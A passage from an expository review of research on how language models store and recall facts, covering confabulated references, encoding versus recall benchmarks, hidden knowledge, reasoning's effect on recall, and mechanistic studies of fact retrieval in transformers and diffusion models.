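Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, combined model size and topic rarity in one formula. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, ranging from climate change (about 1.2 million published works) to school dropout prevention in rural areas (32 works). An automated service, SourceVerify, checked the 8,913 references the models returned. Each reference received a score between 0 and 1 for how well its details matched a real work, multiplied by a score for relevance.

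Smith co-founded SourceVerify, so his co-authors organized a separate check by human raters. In 301 ratings, the service never marked a fabricated reference as real, though it failed to confirm 17 that were real.

For 16 models with known sizes, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, the best fit was

$$\text{quality} = \sigma(1.48\log_{10}P + 0.46\log_{10}S - 5.19), \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

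Here $P$ is the number of parameters in billions, and $S$ is the number of works on the topic in the research catalogue OpenAlex. The S-shaped function $\sigma$ turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. The formula accounts for about 60% of the variation in quality, and model size alone accounts for 42%.

In the middle of the curve, where scores are around 0.5, a model ten times larger scores about 0.35 higher, while a topic with ten times as many works raises the score by only about 0.11. Both effects are smaller near either end. But some topics have far more than ten times as many works as others. According to the formula, changing the topic from rural school dropout to climate change raises the score as much as making the model about 26 times larger.

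The smallest models fill in a template when asked for references. Llama 3.2 1B gave nine references for political science, and eight of them were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Larger models recall more obscure work. The real papers listed by Llama 3.1 8B had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for Llama 3.1 405B.

DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model with a known size at 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change but only 0.43 on rural school dropout. Smith and colleagues estimate that a score of 0.90 on the second topic would take about 50 trillion parameters, but the published constants give about 33 trillion. Like the quadrillion figure, this is a rough extrapolation, and changing the coefficient for size by one standard error moves the answer to anywhere between 18 and 66 trillion.

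The researchers' explanation is based on superposition. A model has far more facts to represent than its vectors have dimensions, so it represents them as overlapping directions, and reading out one fact also picks up a little of many others as noise. Frequent facts have a stronger signal, and larger models have less noise because their directions overlap less. The model recalls a fact when the fact's signal is stronger than the noise. If this is right, a rare fact can be in the weights and still be too faint to read. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their data are consistent with this explanation but don't rule out others.

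The formula may not apply to other kinds of fact. The number of works on a topic is only a proxy for how often its facts appear in the training data, and it also affects the difficulty of the task. A model asked for ten works on a topic that has only 32 must name almost a third of the literature, whereas for climate change it can choose ten famous papers from a million. Some of the apparent effect of frequency probably comes from this freedom of choice.

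### Too few bits per fact

A model's weights can hold a limited amount of information. Smith and colleagues cite an estimate by Allen-Zhu and Li of about two bits of knowledge per parameter, which would give an eight-billion-parameter model a capacity of about 16 billion bits. A birthday takes about 8.5 bits, the base-2 logarithm of 365. The model could therefore hold almost two billion birthdays, but only if it stored nothing else, including whose birthdays they were.

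In *The Cost of Compression*, Wang, Xu and Guo (2026) worked out what happens when there isn't enough room. Suppose there are many possible questions, each with $K$ equally likely answers and no pattern connecting them. A learner sees the answers to a share $s$ of the questions and can keep an average of $r$ bits for each answer it saw. Its error rate over all the questions is then

$$\text{error} \;\ge\; s\,\delta^*(r) + (1-s)\,\frac{K-1}{K}$$

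The second term is the cost of guessing on questions the learner never saw, which is also the subject of the singleton bound. The first term is the cost of storing seen facts too coarsely. $\delta^*(r)$ is the lowest error rate anyone can achieve with $r$ bits per fact, and it comes from a standard result in information theory. To get a share $D$ of the stored answers wrong, a learner needs at least

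$$R(D) = \log_2 K - h(D) - D\log_2(K-1)$$

bits per fact, where $h(D) = -D\log_2 D-(1-D)\log_2(1-D)$. The first term on the right is the cost of perfect storage, and the other two are the saving from tolerating errors. A learner that may get some answers wrong can use one stored list to stand for many similar lists, so it needs fewer bits to say which list it means.

With ten possible answers, storing a fact perfectly takes 3.32 bits, so 160 bits hold about 48 facts. The table shows the lowest possible error rates when there are 5,000 questions in total and the learner spreads its 160 bits evenly over everything it has seen.

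| Facts seen | Bits per fact | Errors on seen facts | Errors on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.20 | 1% | 89.1% |
| 500 | 0.32 | 65% | 87.5% |
| 2,000 | 0.08 | 79% | 85.5% |

Training on more facts slightly improves overall accuracy but makes recall of each seen fact much less reliable. A learner could avoid this loss by storing 48 facts properly and ignoring the rest, so limited memory alone doesn't make extra training data harmful.

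Wang and colleagues looked for the same pattern in real models. They taught Qwen3-8B random pairings of invented names with digits, training only a small set of added weights. As the number of pairings grew, the model made more mistakes on pairings it had been trained on, and adding more weights delayed this rise in errors. Another model began to fail on reworded questions at lower loads than on questions close to the training wording, so overcrowding first looked like a recall problem and only later like missing knowledge.

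Real facts have patterns that random digits lack. The models could handle more questions before errors rose when many of the questions depended on a few underlying facts. The experiments show that a model can be trained on a fact and still store it badly, but don't show how close the largest models are to their limits.

### Separating encoding from recall

These studies all score answers to questions, so none of them can distinguish a fact the model never stored from one it can't recall. Calderon and colleagues built the WikiProfile benchmark to make that distinction. It has 2,150 facts with ten test items for each, and they used it to collect more than four million answers from 13 models.

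One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of another band, Friends Again. The two encoding items for this fact include the opening of the Wikipedia article, up to the words "along with bassist". In one, the model has to continue the passage, and in the other it has to answer a question about it. The four knowledge questions don't include the passage. Two ask for the bassist and two ask for the band, and in each pair one question is worded closely to the article and the other more naturally.

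A model answers each item $q$ eight times. If $c$ of the answers are correct and $i$ are incorrect, the item's grade is

$$g(q)=\frac{c}{c+i}$$

The model encodes the fact if it scores above 0.5 on at least one of the two passage items, and knows it only if it scores above 0.5 on all four questions. The researchers tested knowledge twice, once with thinking (step-by-step text the model writes before its answer) and once without. They didn't allow thinking in the encoding test because a model might then work out an answer it hadn't stored.

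Each fact then has one of five profiles. In an encoding failure, the model neither encodes nor knows the fact. In a recall failure, it encodes the fact but doesn't know it even with thinking. In direct recall, it knows an encoded fact without thinking, and in recall with thinking, it knows an encoded fact only with thinking. In inference without encoding, it gets the fact right with thinking although it failed both passage items. This last profile accounted for less than 1% of facts in each model below. The final column is calculated from the other figures.

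| Model | Encoding failure | Recall failure | Recall with thinking | Direct recall | Direct recall as a share of encoded facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2% | 13.0% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.7% | 28.9% | 3.6% | 10.4% | 24% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1% | 31.6% | 8.6% | 36.2% | 47% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.1% | 19.6% | 10.3% | 65.7% | 69% |
| GPT-5 | 4.0% | 12.2% | 21.5% | 61.6% | 65% |
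| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6% | 10.9% | 14.9% | 72.2% | 74% |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encoded at least 95% of the facts, but without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro couldn't recall about a quarter of them and GPT-5 couldn't recall about a third. With thinking, these shares fell to 11–12%. All 13 models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may well do better.

The definitions account for part of this gap. A model counts as encoding a fact if it passes either of two items, but it must pass four items to count as knowing it. On just the two questions in the article's direction, GPT-5 without thinking recalled 82.9% of the facts it had encoded, so about half of its recall failures come from also requiring the reverse questions. The choice of threshold matters less, since the best models still encoded nearly all the facts when the researchers required a grade above 0.99.

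The last column of the table suggests that larger models both store more facts and recall a larger share of the facts they store. Gemma 3 1B directly recalled 6% of the facts it had encoded, and the 27-billion-parameter version recalled 47%, even though its encoded facts included many more obscure ones. Calderon and colleagues conclude instead that making a model larger increases what it stores but doesn't necessarily help it recall. Recall failures do make up a larger share of all facts in larger models, but mainly because a small model has encoded so few facts that it could fail to recall.

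### What completing a passage proves

A model might complete a Wikipedia passage correctly without having stored the fact, because the passage contains clues. The openings are typically about 100 words long, which could be enough to narrow down a place or a date. The researchers selected facts that a reader couldn't easily guess, such as the name "Bobby Paterson" in a passage about a Glasgow band. When tested with the same passages, Gemma 3 1B encoded only about 14% of the facts, so the text alone doesn't give most of the answers away. But larger models are also better at guessing. A stricter control would use passages about events after a model's training ended, because every correct completion would then have to be a guess.

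A model can complete a memorized sentence about Paterson without having the fact it states, just as a person can recite a line of a song in a language they don't speak. Calderon and colleagues accept this, so they count a fact as known only if the model can also answer questions about it. But passage completion, their test of whether a fact is encoded, does pick out something the model can use. In models trained to reason, thinking recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts that the model couldn't recall directly, but no more than about 20% of the facts it hadn't encoded. If passage completion were only skilled guessing or recitation, it shouldn't predict recovery this well.

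The choice of Wikipedia biases the results more seriously in the models' favor. The researchers picked facts that models were likely to have encoded, so that they could test small models too. Developers value Wikipedia as training text, and other websites copy it. Even its least-visited articles cover subjects that somebody thought worth an encyclopedia entry. The 95–98% figure is therefore weak evidence of how much models have encoded from a company's product manuals or a local newspaper's archive.

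### Rare facts and reversed questions

Within Wikipedia, popularity affected recall much more than encoding. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from the most-visited fifth of articles and 94.5% from the least-visited fifth. It directly recalled 84.6% of the encoded facts from the most-visited group but only 63.3% from the least-visited group. Page views are an imperfect measure of how often a fact occurs in training text, and Calderon and colleagues expect a better measure to show a wider gap.

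This changes the explanation of why large models do worse on long-tail facts, but not the explanation for small models. In the three smallest Gemma models, the gap between popular and long-tail facts was not clearly smaller for encoding than for recall, so missing facts still explain much of their difficulty with the long tail.

Models also have trouble with questions that reverse the order of the text they learned from. Berglund and colleagues called this the reversal curse after finding that a model trained on "A is B" often can't answer a question whose answer is A. This is unsurprising given how models train. The article names the band before the bassist, so training rewards the model for predicting "Paterson" from "Love and Money" but never for the reverse. GPT-5 directly recalled 74% of its encoded facts on reverse questions, about nine percentage points less than on direct ones.

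The difficulty disappeared when the models only had to pick the right answer from four options. Nine of the 13 did better on reverse questions than on direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues take this to mean that the models have learned the link in both directions and that their only failure is in recalling it.

The test doesn't fully support that conclusion. Once "Love and Money" is among the options, the model can start from the band and check whether it leads to Paterson, which is the direction it learned. It could answer every reverse question correctly this way without having stored any link from Paterson to the band. The multiple-choice result shows that the weights hold enough information to identify the answer, but not that the link is stored in both directions.

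### Knowledge that never reaches the answer

Some researchers look for unrecalled facts inside the model instead of giving it a helpful passage. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) measures a model's knowledge of a fact by pairing each right answer to a question with each plausible wrong one. The score is the share of pairs in which the right answer ranks higher. An external ranking uses the model's word probabilities. An internal ranking uses a probe, which is a simple classifier trained on the model's internal vectors, with other questions, to tell right answers from wrong ones. If the internal ranking scores higher, the model has hidden knowledge.

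The study tested three open-weight models with about 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a book or which company made a vehicle, and collected 1,000 answers to each question. The inside ranking was better for every model and type of question, by 40% on average. The difference ranged from 14% for a Llama model to 57% for a Gemma model.

One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. BMW makes an engine with the same code, and the Gemma model gave "BMW" a probability of 76%. The model never wrote "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts, but the probe still ranked that answer first.

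In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one although the model had never produced it. Some of these rankings will be luck, especially where there were few wrong answers to compare. Using the probe to choose among the model's 1,000 answers raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the right answer had always been among them, so most of the possible gain was missed because the models never generated the right answer.

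The three models had only seven to nine billion parameters, and larger models may have less hidden knowledge. Calderon and colleagues suggest that hidden knowledge is the same thing as the recall failures they describe, and that a better prompt would bring out many of the facts that only a probe seems to detect. This is plausible, but nobody has yet tried both methods on the same facts and models.

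A user can get at some of this knowledge without a probe by proposing an answer and asking the model whether it is right. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) studied the generation-verification gap, the difference between producing a fact and checking it. They taught eight open models 150 invented facts, including that a medicine called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. During training, the models could confirm a fact before they could state it. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, their ability to state the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to confirm them declined slowly.

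They also replaced the answers with new ones. The models began giving the new answers but still confirmed the old ones as well. Nothing in the new text indicated that the old answers were now wrong.

Davidson and colleagues found a similar gap in leading models. GPT-5.4 could state the final score of only about half of a set of NBA games from around 2013. When the researchers proposed scores, it accepted 80% of the true ones and rejected 88% of the false ones. So if two friends disagree about a score and one of them is right, a model asked about each claim separately would accept only the correct score about 70% of the time and only the wrong one about 2% of the time.

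Part of this advantage arises because a yes-or-no question is easier to guess. A model that could recall half of the scores and guessed at random on the rest would get 75% of the checks right. GPT-5.4 got 84%, so it had stored some information about games whose score it couldn't state. That information need not include the exact score, since knowledge of which team won is enough to reject many false scores.

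### When reasoning helps recall

A question such as where a band played its first concert has no steps to work through, so it isn't obvious why reasoning should help a model answer it. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, tested this on models whose reasoning can be switched on and off. They drew up to 100 answers per question and counted how often at least one was right. Reasoning raised this figure for every model, in some cases almost doubling it for Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA Verified. It didn't help more on questions with several steps than on simple ones, so the improvement probably didn't come from breaking questions down.

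Some of the benefit of reasoning comes from the extra computation, regardless of the reasoning's content. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the words "Let me think", repeated to the same length. Accuracy on SimpleQA Verified rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% with this filler. A single "Let me think" helped less, so the improvement didn't come only from switching to reasoning mode. On this benchmark, the benefit increased with the amount of filler up to about 2,000 tokens, then declined.

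The content of the reasoning also matters. Without reasoning, the same model answered incorrectly when asked to name the tenth king of Nepal. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and arrived at Birendra. The researchers then switched reasoning off and gave the model the facts from its own list, leaving out the statement that Birendra was the tenth. It answered correctly, but failed when they gave it meaningless text of similar length instead. Across both question sets, supplying such facts recovered most of the improvement from reasoning. The researchers call this effect factual priming.

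The WikiProfile results fit this explanation. Thinking raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20.1 points for facts from rarely visited articles and by 11.3 for facts from popular ones. It raised GPT-5's recall by 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, which nearly closed the gap between them. A model that lists possible bands and checks each one turns a reverse question into several direct ones, so this improvement doesn't require a stored link in the reverse direction either.

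Calderon and colleagues also checked whether thinking just produces more varied answers, one of which happens to be right. In models trained to reason, the right answer became more consistent across the eight attempts, which variety alone can't explain. Gemma 3 models prompted to think step by step more often got at least one answer right, but they were right less consistently. Models may therefore need special training to recall facts usefully by thinking.

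Models could probably learn to recall stored facts better. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), Ma and Hewitt found that reasoning models don't do their best reasoning on factual questions by default. Explicitly telling them to think step by step improved their answers to trivia, though they didn't need this instruction for mathematics. Reinforcement learning on factual questions also improved recall.

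### When reasoning adds errors

A model can recall false facts while reasoning. Gekhman and Aharoni's team used a model with web search to check the facts in each piece of reasoning. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of final answers were right when all of these facts were true, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. On their other question set, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Hard questions probably lead to both false facts and wrong answers, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with false facts were still right less often, but the difference looked considerably smaller. Keeping only reasoning with true facts would have raised accuracy on SimpleQA Verified from 27.9% to 31.3%.

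Other studies report that reasoning models hallucinate more. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI reported that o3 had a hallucination rate of 33% on questions about public figures, compared with 16% for the older o1. But o3 also answered more questions correctly, 59% compared with 47%. Both models reason, and they differ in other ways, so the comparison provides little evidence about the effect of reasoning. As with Mythos 5.1, accuracy and errors can both rise when a model abstains less often.

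In ordinary use, reasoning could also turn an "I don't know" into a confident mistake. WikiProfile can't rule out this side effect because its grades exclude responses in which the model doesn't attempt an answer. Such responses were very rare, so each extra right answer meant one fewer wrong answer.

Davidson and colleagues found no meaningful improvement in stating facts when they increased the reasoning effort of leading models. With more effort, OpenAI's models also became more likely to accept whatever answer the user proposed, true or false, while Google's became less likely to. The lack of improvement conflicts with the two studies in which thinking helped, but those studies compared thinking with none at all. Davidson and colleagues compared levels of effort, and a little reasoning may already provide most of the benefit. Their questions were also about share prices, basketball scores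 and lottery numbers, and recalling last week's lottery numbers doesn't help a model recall this week's in the way that listing the kings of Nepal helps it reach the next one.

For models trained to reason, there is strong evidence that reasoning helps them recall facts that have useful connections to other facts. The evidence that reasoning raises error rates is weaker, and much of it may reflect changes in how often models attempt an answer.

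### Whether storage is all or nothing

Kandpal and colleagues seem to disagree with Calderon and colleagues about rare facts, but the two groups tested different things. Both found that many rare facts are missing from small models. For large models, Calderon and colleagues showed that a wrong answer about an obscure Wikipedia subject is usually weak evidence that the fact is missing. The older explanation, that the model never stored the fact, probably still holds for many facts too rare for Wikipedia.

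The main disagreement is over how to make further gains. Calderon and colleagues expect them to come less from larger models than from better use of what models already store. However, Smith and colleagues' formula and the Gemma results suggest that larger models would also recall better. If facts interfere with one another in the weights, the extra room in a larger model makes each one easier to retrieve.

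Wang and colleagues' result raises the further possibility that a model stores some facts only in part. Its weights might narrow the bassist of Love and Money to a few Scottish musicians, and the Wikipedia passage might supply the remaining information. WikiProfile would count that fact as encoded, though the weights alone could not have produced the name.

Thinking helps to separate these cases. A passage adds outside information, but everything a model writes while thinking comes from its weights and the question. When thinking reliably recovers an answer that nobody could guess, the weights must have held enough to identify it. Thinking recovered more than half of the encoded facts that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro couldn't recall directly. Even with thinking, each model failed to recall 11–12% of the facts in the benchmark. Nobody yet knows whether those answers are stored in full but can't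 be recalled, or are stored only in part.

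## How a transformer retrieves a fact

When a model fails to answer a question, further questions can't always show whether it stores the fact in full, in part or not at all. Researchers can also trace the computation inside the network that turns a prompt into an answer. Most of this work uses prompts like "The Space Needle is located in the city of". The main studies of left-to-right models broadly agree that MLP sublayers add information about the subject to the vector at "Needle", and that attention heads carry some of it to "of". They disagree about which parts of the network store the fact.

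### MLP sublayers as key-value memories

The MLP sublayers contain about two thirds of a typical transformer's weights, so they are an obvious place to look for stored facts. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, compared each one to a lookup table. Leaving out small constant terms, the sublayer computes

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i f(x\cdot k_i)\,v_i$$

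Here $x$ is the vector at one token position. Each key $k_i$ is a row of the first weight matrix, and its value $v_i$ is the corresponding row of the second. The product $x\cdot k_i$ measures how well the vector matches the key, and the function $f$ sets negative matches to zero. The output is a sum of the values, weighted by how well their keys match. At the token "Needle", for instance, a key that matches the name "Space Needle" could add a value that makes "Seattle" more probable.

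The researchers tested this idea on a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. For each of 160 randomly chosen keys, they collected the 25 pieces of text that activated it most strongly and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key. One key in the first layer responded to text ending in the word "substitutes", and one in the last layer responded to text about television shows. A pattern had to occur in only three of the 25 texts to count, but together the patterns covered 65–80% of the texts.

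The evidence about values is weaker. The team converted each value into a ranking of the vocabulary and compared the top-ranked word with the word that followed the text best matching the value's key. The two almost never agreed in the lower ten layers, and they agreed at most about 3.5% of the time in the upper layers. That is thousands of times better than chance, but most values still don't simply hold the next word.

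The sublayer usually combines many memories rather than looking up a single one. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 memories in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top word differed from every individual memory's top word. The study used ordinary text rather than factual prompts, so it showed how an MLP could store facts but didn't establish that MLPs store them this way.

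Researchers still use this picture. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares the memories with a popular alternative, a separate network that learns to break a model's internal activity into meaningful parts. It finds the alternative only slightly easier to interpret.

### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues wanted to know which internal states a factual answer depends on. They studied GPT-2 XL, the 48-layer version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, and ran it in three ways on each prompt:

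- In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers save every vector in the grid of tokens and layers.
- In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens. The model loses information about the subject, and "Seattle" usually becomes less probable.
- In the restored run, they keep the noise but replace one vector, at one token and one layer, with its saved clean version. The model computes everything after that point as usual.

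If $P[o]$ is the probability of the right answer in the clean run, $P_*[o]$ its probability in the corrupted run and $P_{*,h}[o]$ its probability after restoring the vector $h$, then

$$\text{total effect} = P[o]-P_*[o], \qquad \text{indirect effect of } h = P_{*,h}[o]-P_*[o]$$

Suppose the noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 60% to 10%, and restoring one vector raises it to 40%. The total effect is 50 percentage points, and that vector's indirect effect is 30.

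Across 1,000 factual statements, the average total effect was 18.6 points. Indirect effects were large at the last token of the prompt in the final layers, which is unsurprising because the model makes its prediction there. They were also large at the last token of the subject in the middle layers, where the average indirect effect peaked at 8.7 points at layer 15. Restoring the layer 15 vector alone, out of several hundred vectors, undid almost half of the damage on average.

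Meng and colleagues also restored the contributions of the MLPs and the attention heads separately. At the last subject token, the effect peaked at 6.6 points for the MLPs but only 1.6 for attention. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt.

Another version of the experiment tested whether the MLPs were necessary. The researchers restored a clean vector at the subject but froze the MLP outputs at that token in their corrupted state. Restoring vectors in the lowest layers then lost its effect, while restoring those in higher layers kept most of it. Freezing attention instead did not cause a similar loss. Apparently, the early vectors identify the subject, but the model needs the middle-layer MLPs to retrieve facts about it.

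Meng and colleagues therefore proposed that each middle-layer MLP takes in a subject's name and produces properties the model has memorized about the subject. They suggested that these properties add up from layer to layer until attention copies the sum to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact, and tested this by rewriting the weights of a single one.

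A large indirect effect at layer 15 shows that the vector there carries information needed for the answer. But that information could have come from the weights of any layer up to that point, because the vector is a running total that includes everything the earlier layers added at that position.

### Three steps from subject to answer

In 2023, Geva and colleagues studied how the information travels during recall. They used about 1,200 prompts for each of two models, GPT-2 XL and the six-billion-parameter GPT-J, and introduced a method called attention knockout, which sets the attention weights on chosen tokens to zero so that the heads at "of" can't read from them directly. They blocked several neighbouring layers at a time (nine in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J) because information blocked in one layer can get through in the next.

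Blocking the subject tokens in the middle-to-upper layers reduced the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other tokens, such as "located in the city", in earlier layers reduced it by 35–45%. So information about the relation reaches the end of the prompt before information about the subject. This order was the same whether the subject or the relation came first in the sentence.

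Geva and colleagues put the results together in a three-step account of recall.

**Enrichment.** The early MLPs add many attributes of the subject to the vector at the subject's last token. To see what this vector contained, the researchers converted it into a ranking of the vocabulary. For Iron Man, GPT-2's top words included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". The researchers then measured what share of the top 50 words also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. At the last subject token, this share rose through the layers to nearly 50%, compared with about 4% for the average of the subject's embeddings in GPT-2. Cancelling the output of ten consecutive early MLPs lowered the share by about 88%, compared with less than 30% for cancelling attention.

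At "Needle", the text so far doesn't show whether the question will be about the building's city, height or architect, so it makes sense for the model to collect a range of information about the building.

Attention carries information from "located in the city" to "of". The vector at "of" now represents the relation needed to complete the prompt.

**Extraction.** Attention heads in the upper layers use that information to pick the right attribute out of the enriched subject vector. In GPT-2, the top word in at least one attention sublayer's contribution at the last token matched the model's final answer for 68.2% of prompts, compared with 31.3% for MLPs. Blocking attention to the subject reduced the figure for attention to 30.2%. Where extraction occurred, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject vector but first in what attention added at the end of the prompt, so attention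 was doing more than copying the subject vector's top word.

The vocabulary rankings are only approximate, especially in early layers, because they come from applying the model's final conversion step to vectors that the model hasn't finished processing. But a bad approximation alone is unlikely to explain why cancelling early MLPs did so much more damage than cancelling attention.

### Where the two accounts differ

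The MLPs at the end of the subject's name are central to both accounts, but Meng and colleagues locate the facts in the middle layers, while Geva and colleagues emphasize earlier ones. Their methods may explain much of this difference. Restoring a running total works best once most of the information has accumulated, whereas cancelling an MLP's output does the most damage in the earlier layers that supply the information.

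The disagreement about attention is harder to resolve. Meng and colleagues argue that attention copies information that the MLPs have retrieved, but Geva and colleagues found evidence that attention heads may store facts too. In about 30% of GPT-2's extractions and 39% of GPT-J's, a head's own weights linked part of the subject's name to the answer. In GPT-2, these links were spread over 150 heads, and the heads involved most often each encoded hundreds of them.

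The test was fairly lenient, since it counted a link if the answer was among a head's top ten words for any token of the name. It also used the tokens' original embeddings, which differ from the vectors the heads receive when the model runs. But if even some of these links are real, the model can store part of a single fact in the MLPs and part in the attention heads.

### Partial answers that add up

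For about a third of the prompts given to GPT-2, the model answered correctly even though no attention sublayer's contribution had the right answer as its top word. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) offer an explanation in *Summing Up The Facts*, arguing that a model combines several weak sources of evidence, none of which needs to identify the answer alone.

Their method relies on the fact that the final vector is a sum. Apart from a rescaling step, the model's score for a word $w$ is

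$$\text{score}(w) \approx u_w\cdot h^{(0)} + \sum_l u_w\cdot a^{(l)} + \sum_l u_w\cdot m^{(l)}$$

where $u_w$ is the output vector for that word, $h^{(0)}$ is the embedding of the last token, and $a^{(l)}$ and $m^{(l)}$ are what attention and the MLP add to it in layer $l$. Researchers can therefore calculate how much each part of the network directly raised or lowered the score of "Italy". They can also divide an attention head's contribution according to which tokens it read from.

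In the prompt "The Colosseum is in the country of", some heads read mainly from "Colosseum" and raise the scores of related words, such as "Italy" and "Rome". Chughtai and colleagues call these subject heads. Relation heads read mainly from "country of" and raise the scores of many countries, without favouring the right one. Mixed heads read from both. The MLPs at the end of the prompt also raise the scores of countries in general.

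"Italy" scores highest because both sets of heads add to its score. Suppose the subject heads add two points each to "Italy" and "Rome", and the relation heads add two points each to "Italy" and "Spain". "Italy" then has four points, while "Rome" and "Spain" have two each. The conversion to probabilities is exponential, so a two-point lead makes "Italy" about seven times as probable as either of the others.

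This account differs from the third step, in which attention selects the attribute needed to complete the prompt. Some subject heads add the same attribute whatever the question is. One raised the score of "basketball" even when the prompt was "Michael Jordan is from the country of". The relation heads add so much to the scores of countries that this mistake rarely matters, though they do not cancel it.

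Chughtai and colleagues also offer a partial explanation of the reversal curse. Recognizing a band and producing its bassist uses different weights from recognizing the bassist and producing the band, so training on one order does not strengthen the other. They describe their evidence as indirect.

The study used a small set of handwritten prompts and mainly one model, Pythia-2.8B. It counted an answer as correct if the answer was among the model's ten highest-scoring words. The heads' roles may also be less distinct in larger models, where preliminary results suggested that relation heads depend more on the subject.

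### Tests on newer models

In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated these experiments on 17 models with up to 14 billion parameters, using 100 prompts for each. In most of the GPT and Llama models, causal tracing again pointed to early MLPs at the last subject token. In Alibaba's Qwen models and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen, restoring early attention also had a large effect.

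Choe and colleagues conclude that Qwen models recall facts mainly through early attention, but their results conflict on this point. They found the layer where the indirect effect was most concentrated, froze its attention or MLP output in the corrupted state, and measured how much of the effect disappeared.

| Model | Effect lost by freezing attention | Effect lost by freezing the MLP |
|---|---|---|
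| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0% | 84% |

By this measure, Qwen depends on its MLPs about as much as Llama does. Choe and colleagues argue that freezing is a poor test of attention, because information can take another route. When they instead deleted the output of five consecutive attention sublayers, Qwen's subject vectors did lose many of their related words.

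Another explanation fits both results. To look up the Space Needle, the model must first combine "Space" and "Needle" at one position, and only attention can do that. If Qwen does this in one or two early layers, deleting attention there would ruin the lookup even if the MLPs store the fact. The differences also don't follow model families closely. For example, Llama 3.2 3B depended on early attention in the deletion test, but Llama 3.1 8B did not.

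*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) examines how many layers Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B need to process a subject's name in order to recall a fact about it. The researchers gave each model 2,000 prompts, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" (answer: "German"), and stopped updating the vectors for the name after a certain layer. On average, the models could still answer correctly if they had processed the name through about six of 32 layers in Llama, or nine of 36 in Qwen.

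They then searched for layers that the name could skip. In each skipped layer, they substituted vectors from a prompt about someone else, such as Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. If the model still answered "German", it didn't need that layer. The remaining path averaged about five layers in Llama and seven in Qwen, and every layer on it was necessary. This is evidence against one MLP retrieving the whole fact, although some layers on the path may only prepare the name for lookup.

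The paper's title calls the process non-contiguous, a term that fits Qwen better than Llama. Nearly four fifths of Qwen's paths skipped at least one layer, compared with one third of Llama's.

More surprisingly, when the researchers let the search continue into later layers, they found a second path for about 80% of prompts in both models. These backup paths were longer and ended much deeper in the network. Sometimes the first part of one path worked with the last part of the other. Meng and colleagues' conjecture that many layers could do the same job therefore looks partly right. However, Hochman and colleagues interfered with the models to force them onto the backup paths, and they acknowledge that an undisturbed model may never use those paths.

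Hochman and colleagues' results also complicate the three-step account, in which the model finishes the subject vector before reading from it. In 44.5% of Llama's main paths and 56% of Qwen's, the finished vector wasn't enough to produce the right answer, and other tokens also had to read from the name earlier. They conclude that the common view that particular MLP layers store particular facts is "simplistic and misleading".

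### Models that don't write from left to right

In a diffusion language model, every position can use information from the text on both sides. Like BERT, these models learn to fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a text. They generate text by starting with hidden tokens and revealing them over several rounds.

In *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, Guo, Mao and Guo (2026) adapted causal tracing to two diffusion language models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B. They hid only the answer in the clean run and both the subject and the answer in the corrupted run, so they didn't need to add noise. They expressed each indirect effect as a share of the total effect.

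In LLaDA, restoring the first layer's attention recovered 24% of the effect, and restoring the MLPs of the next eight layers recovered 78%. Restoring both recovered 94%. No single MLP accounted for more than about 3%, so here too the lookup is spread over many layers.

To find out what the first attention layer contributes, the researchers restricted which tokens the subject's tokens could attend to in that layer. Allowing attention only to the words of the relation preserved 84% of the layer's effect, while allowing it only to the other tokens of the subject preserved 21%. The 84% figure has a standard error of about 18 points, but the difference is large. In a diffusion model, then, the vector at "Needle" already contains information about the question when the early MLPs process it. The model can look up the Space Needle's city directly, without first collecting general facts about the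 building.

The same process worked in reverse. When Guo and colleagues hid the subject and left the object visible, attention brought the relation to the object's position, and the early MLPs there supplied information about the subject. Diffusion models learn to fill gaps in both directions, so this result fits the view that the reversal curse comes from learning to predict text in only one direction.

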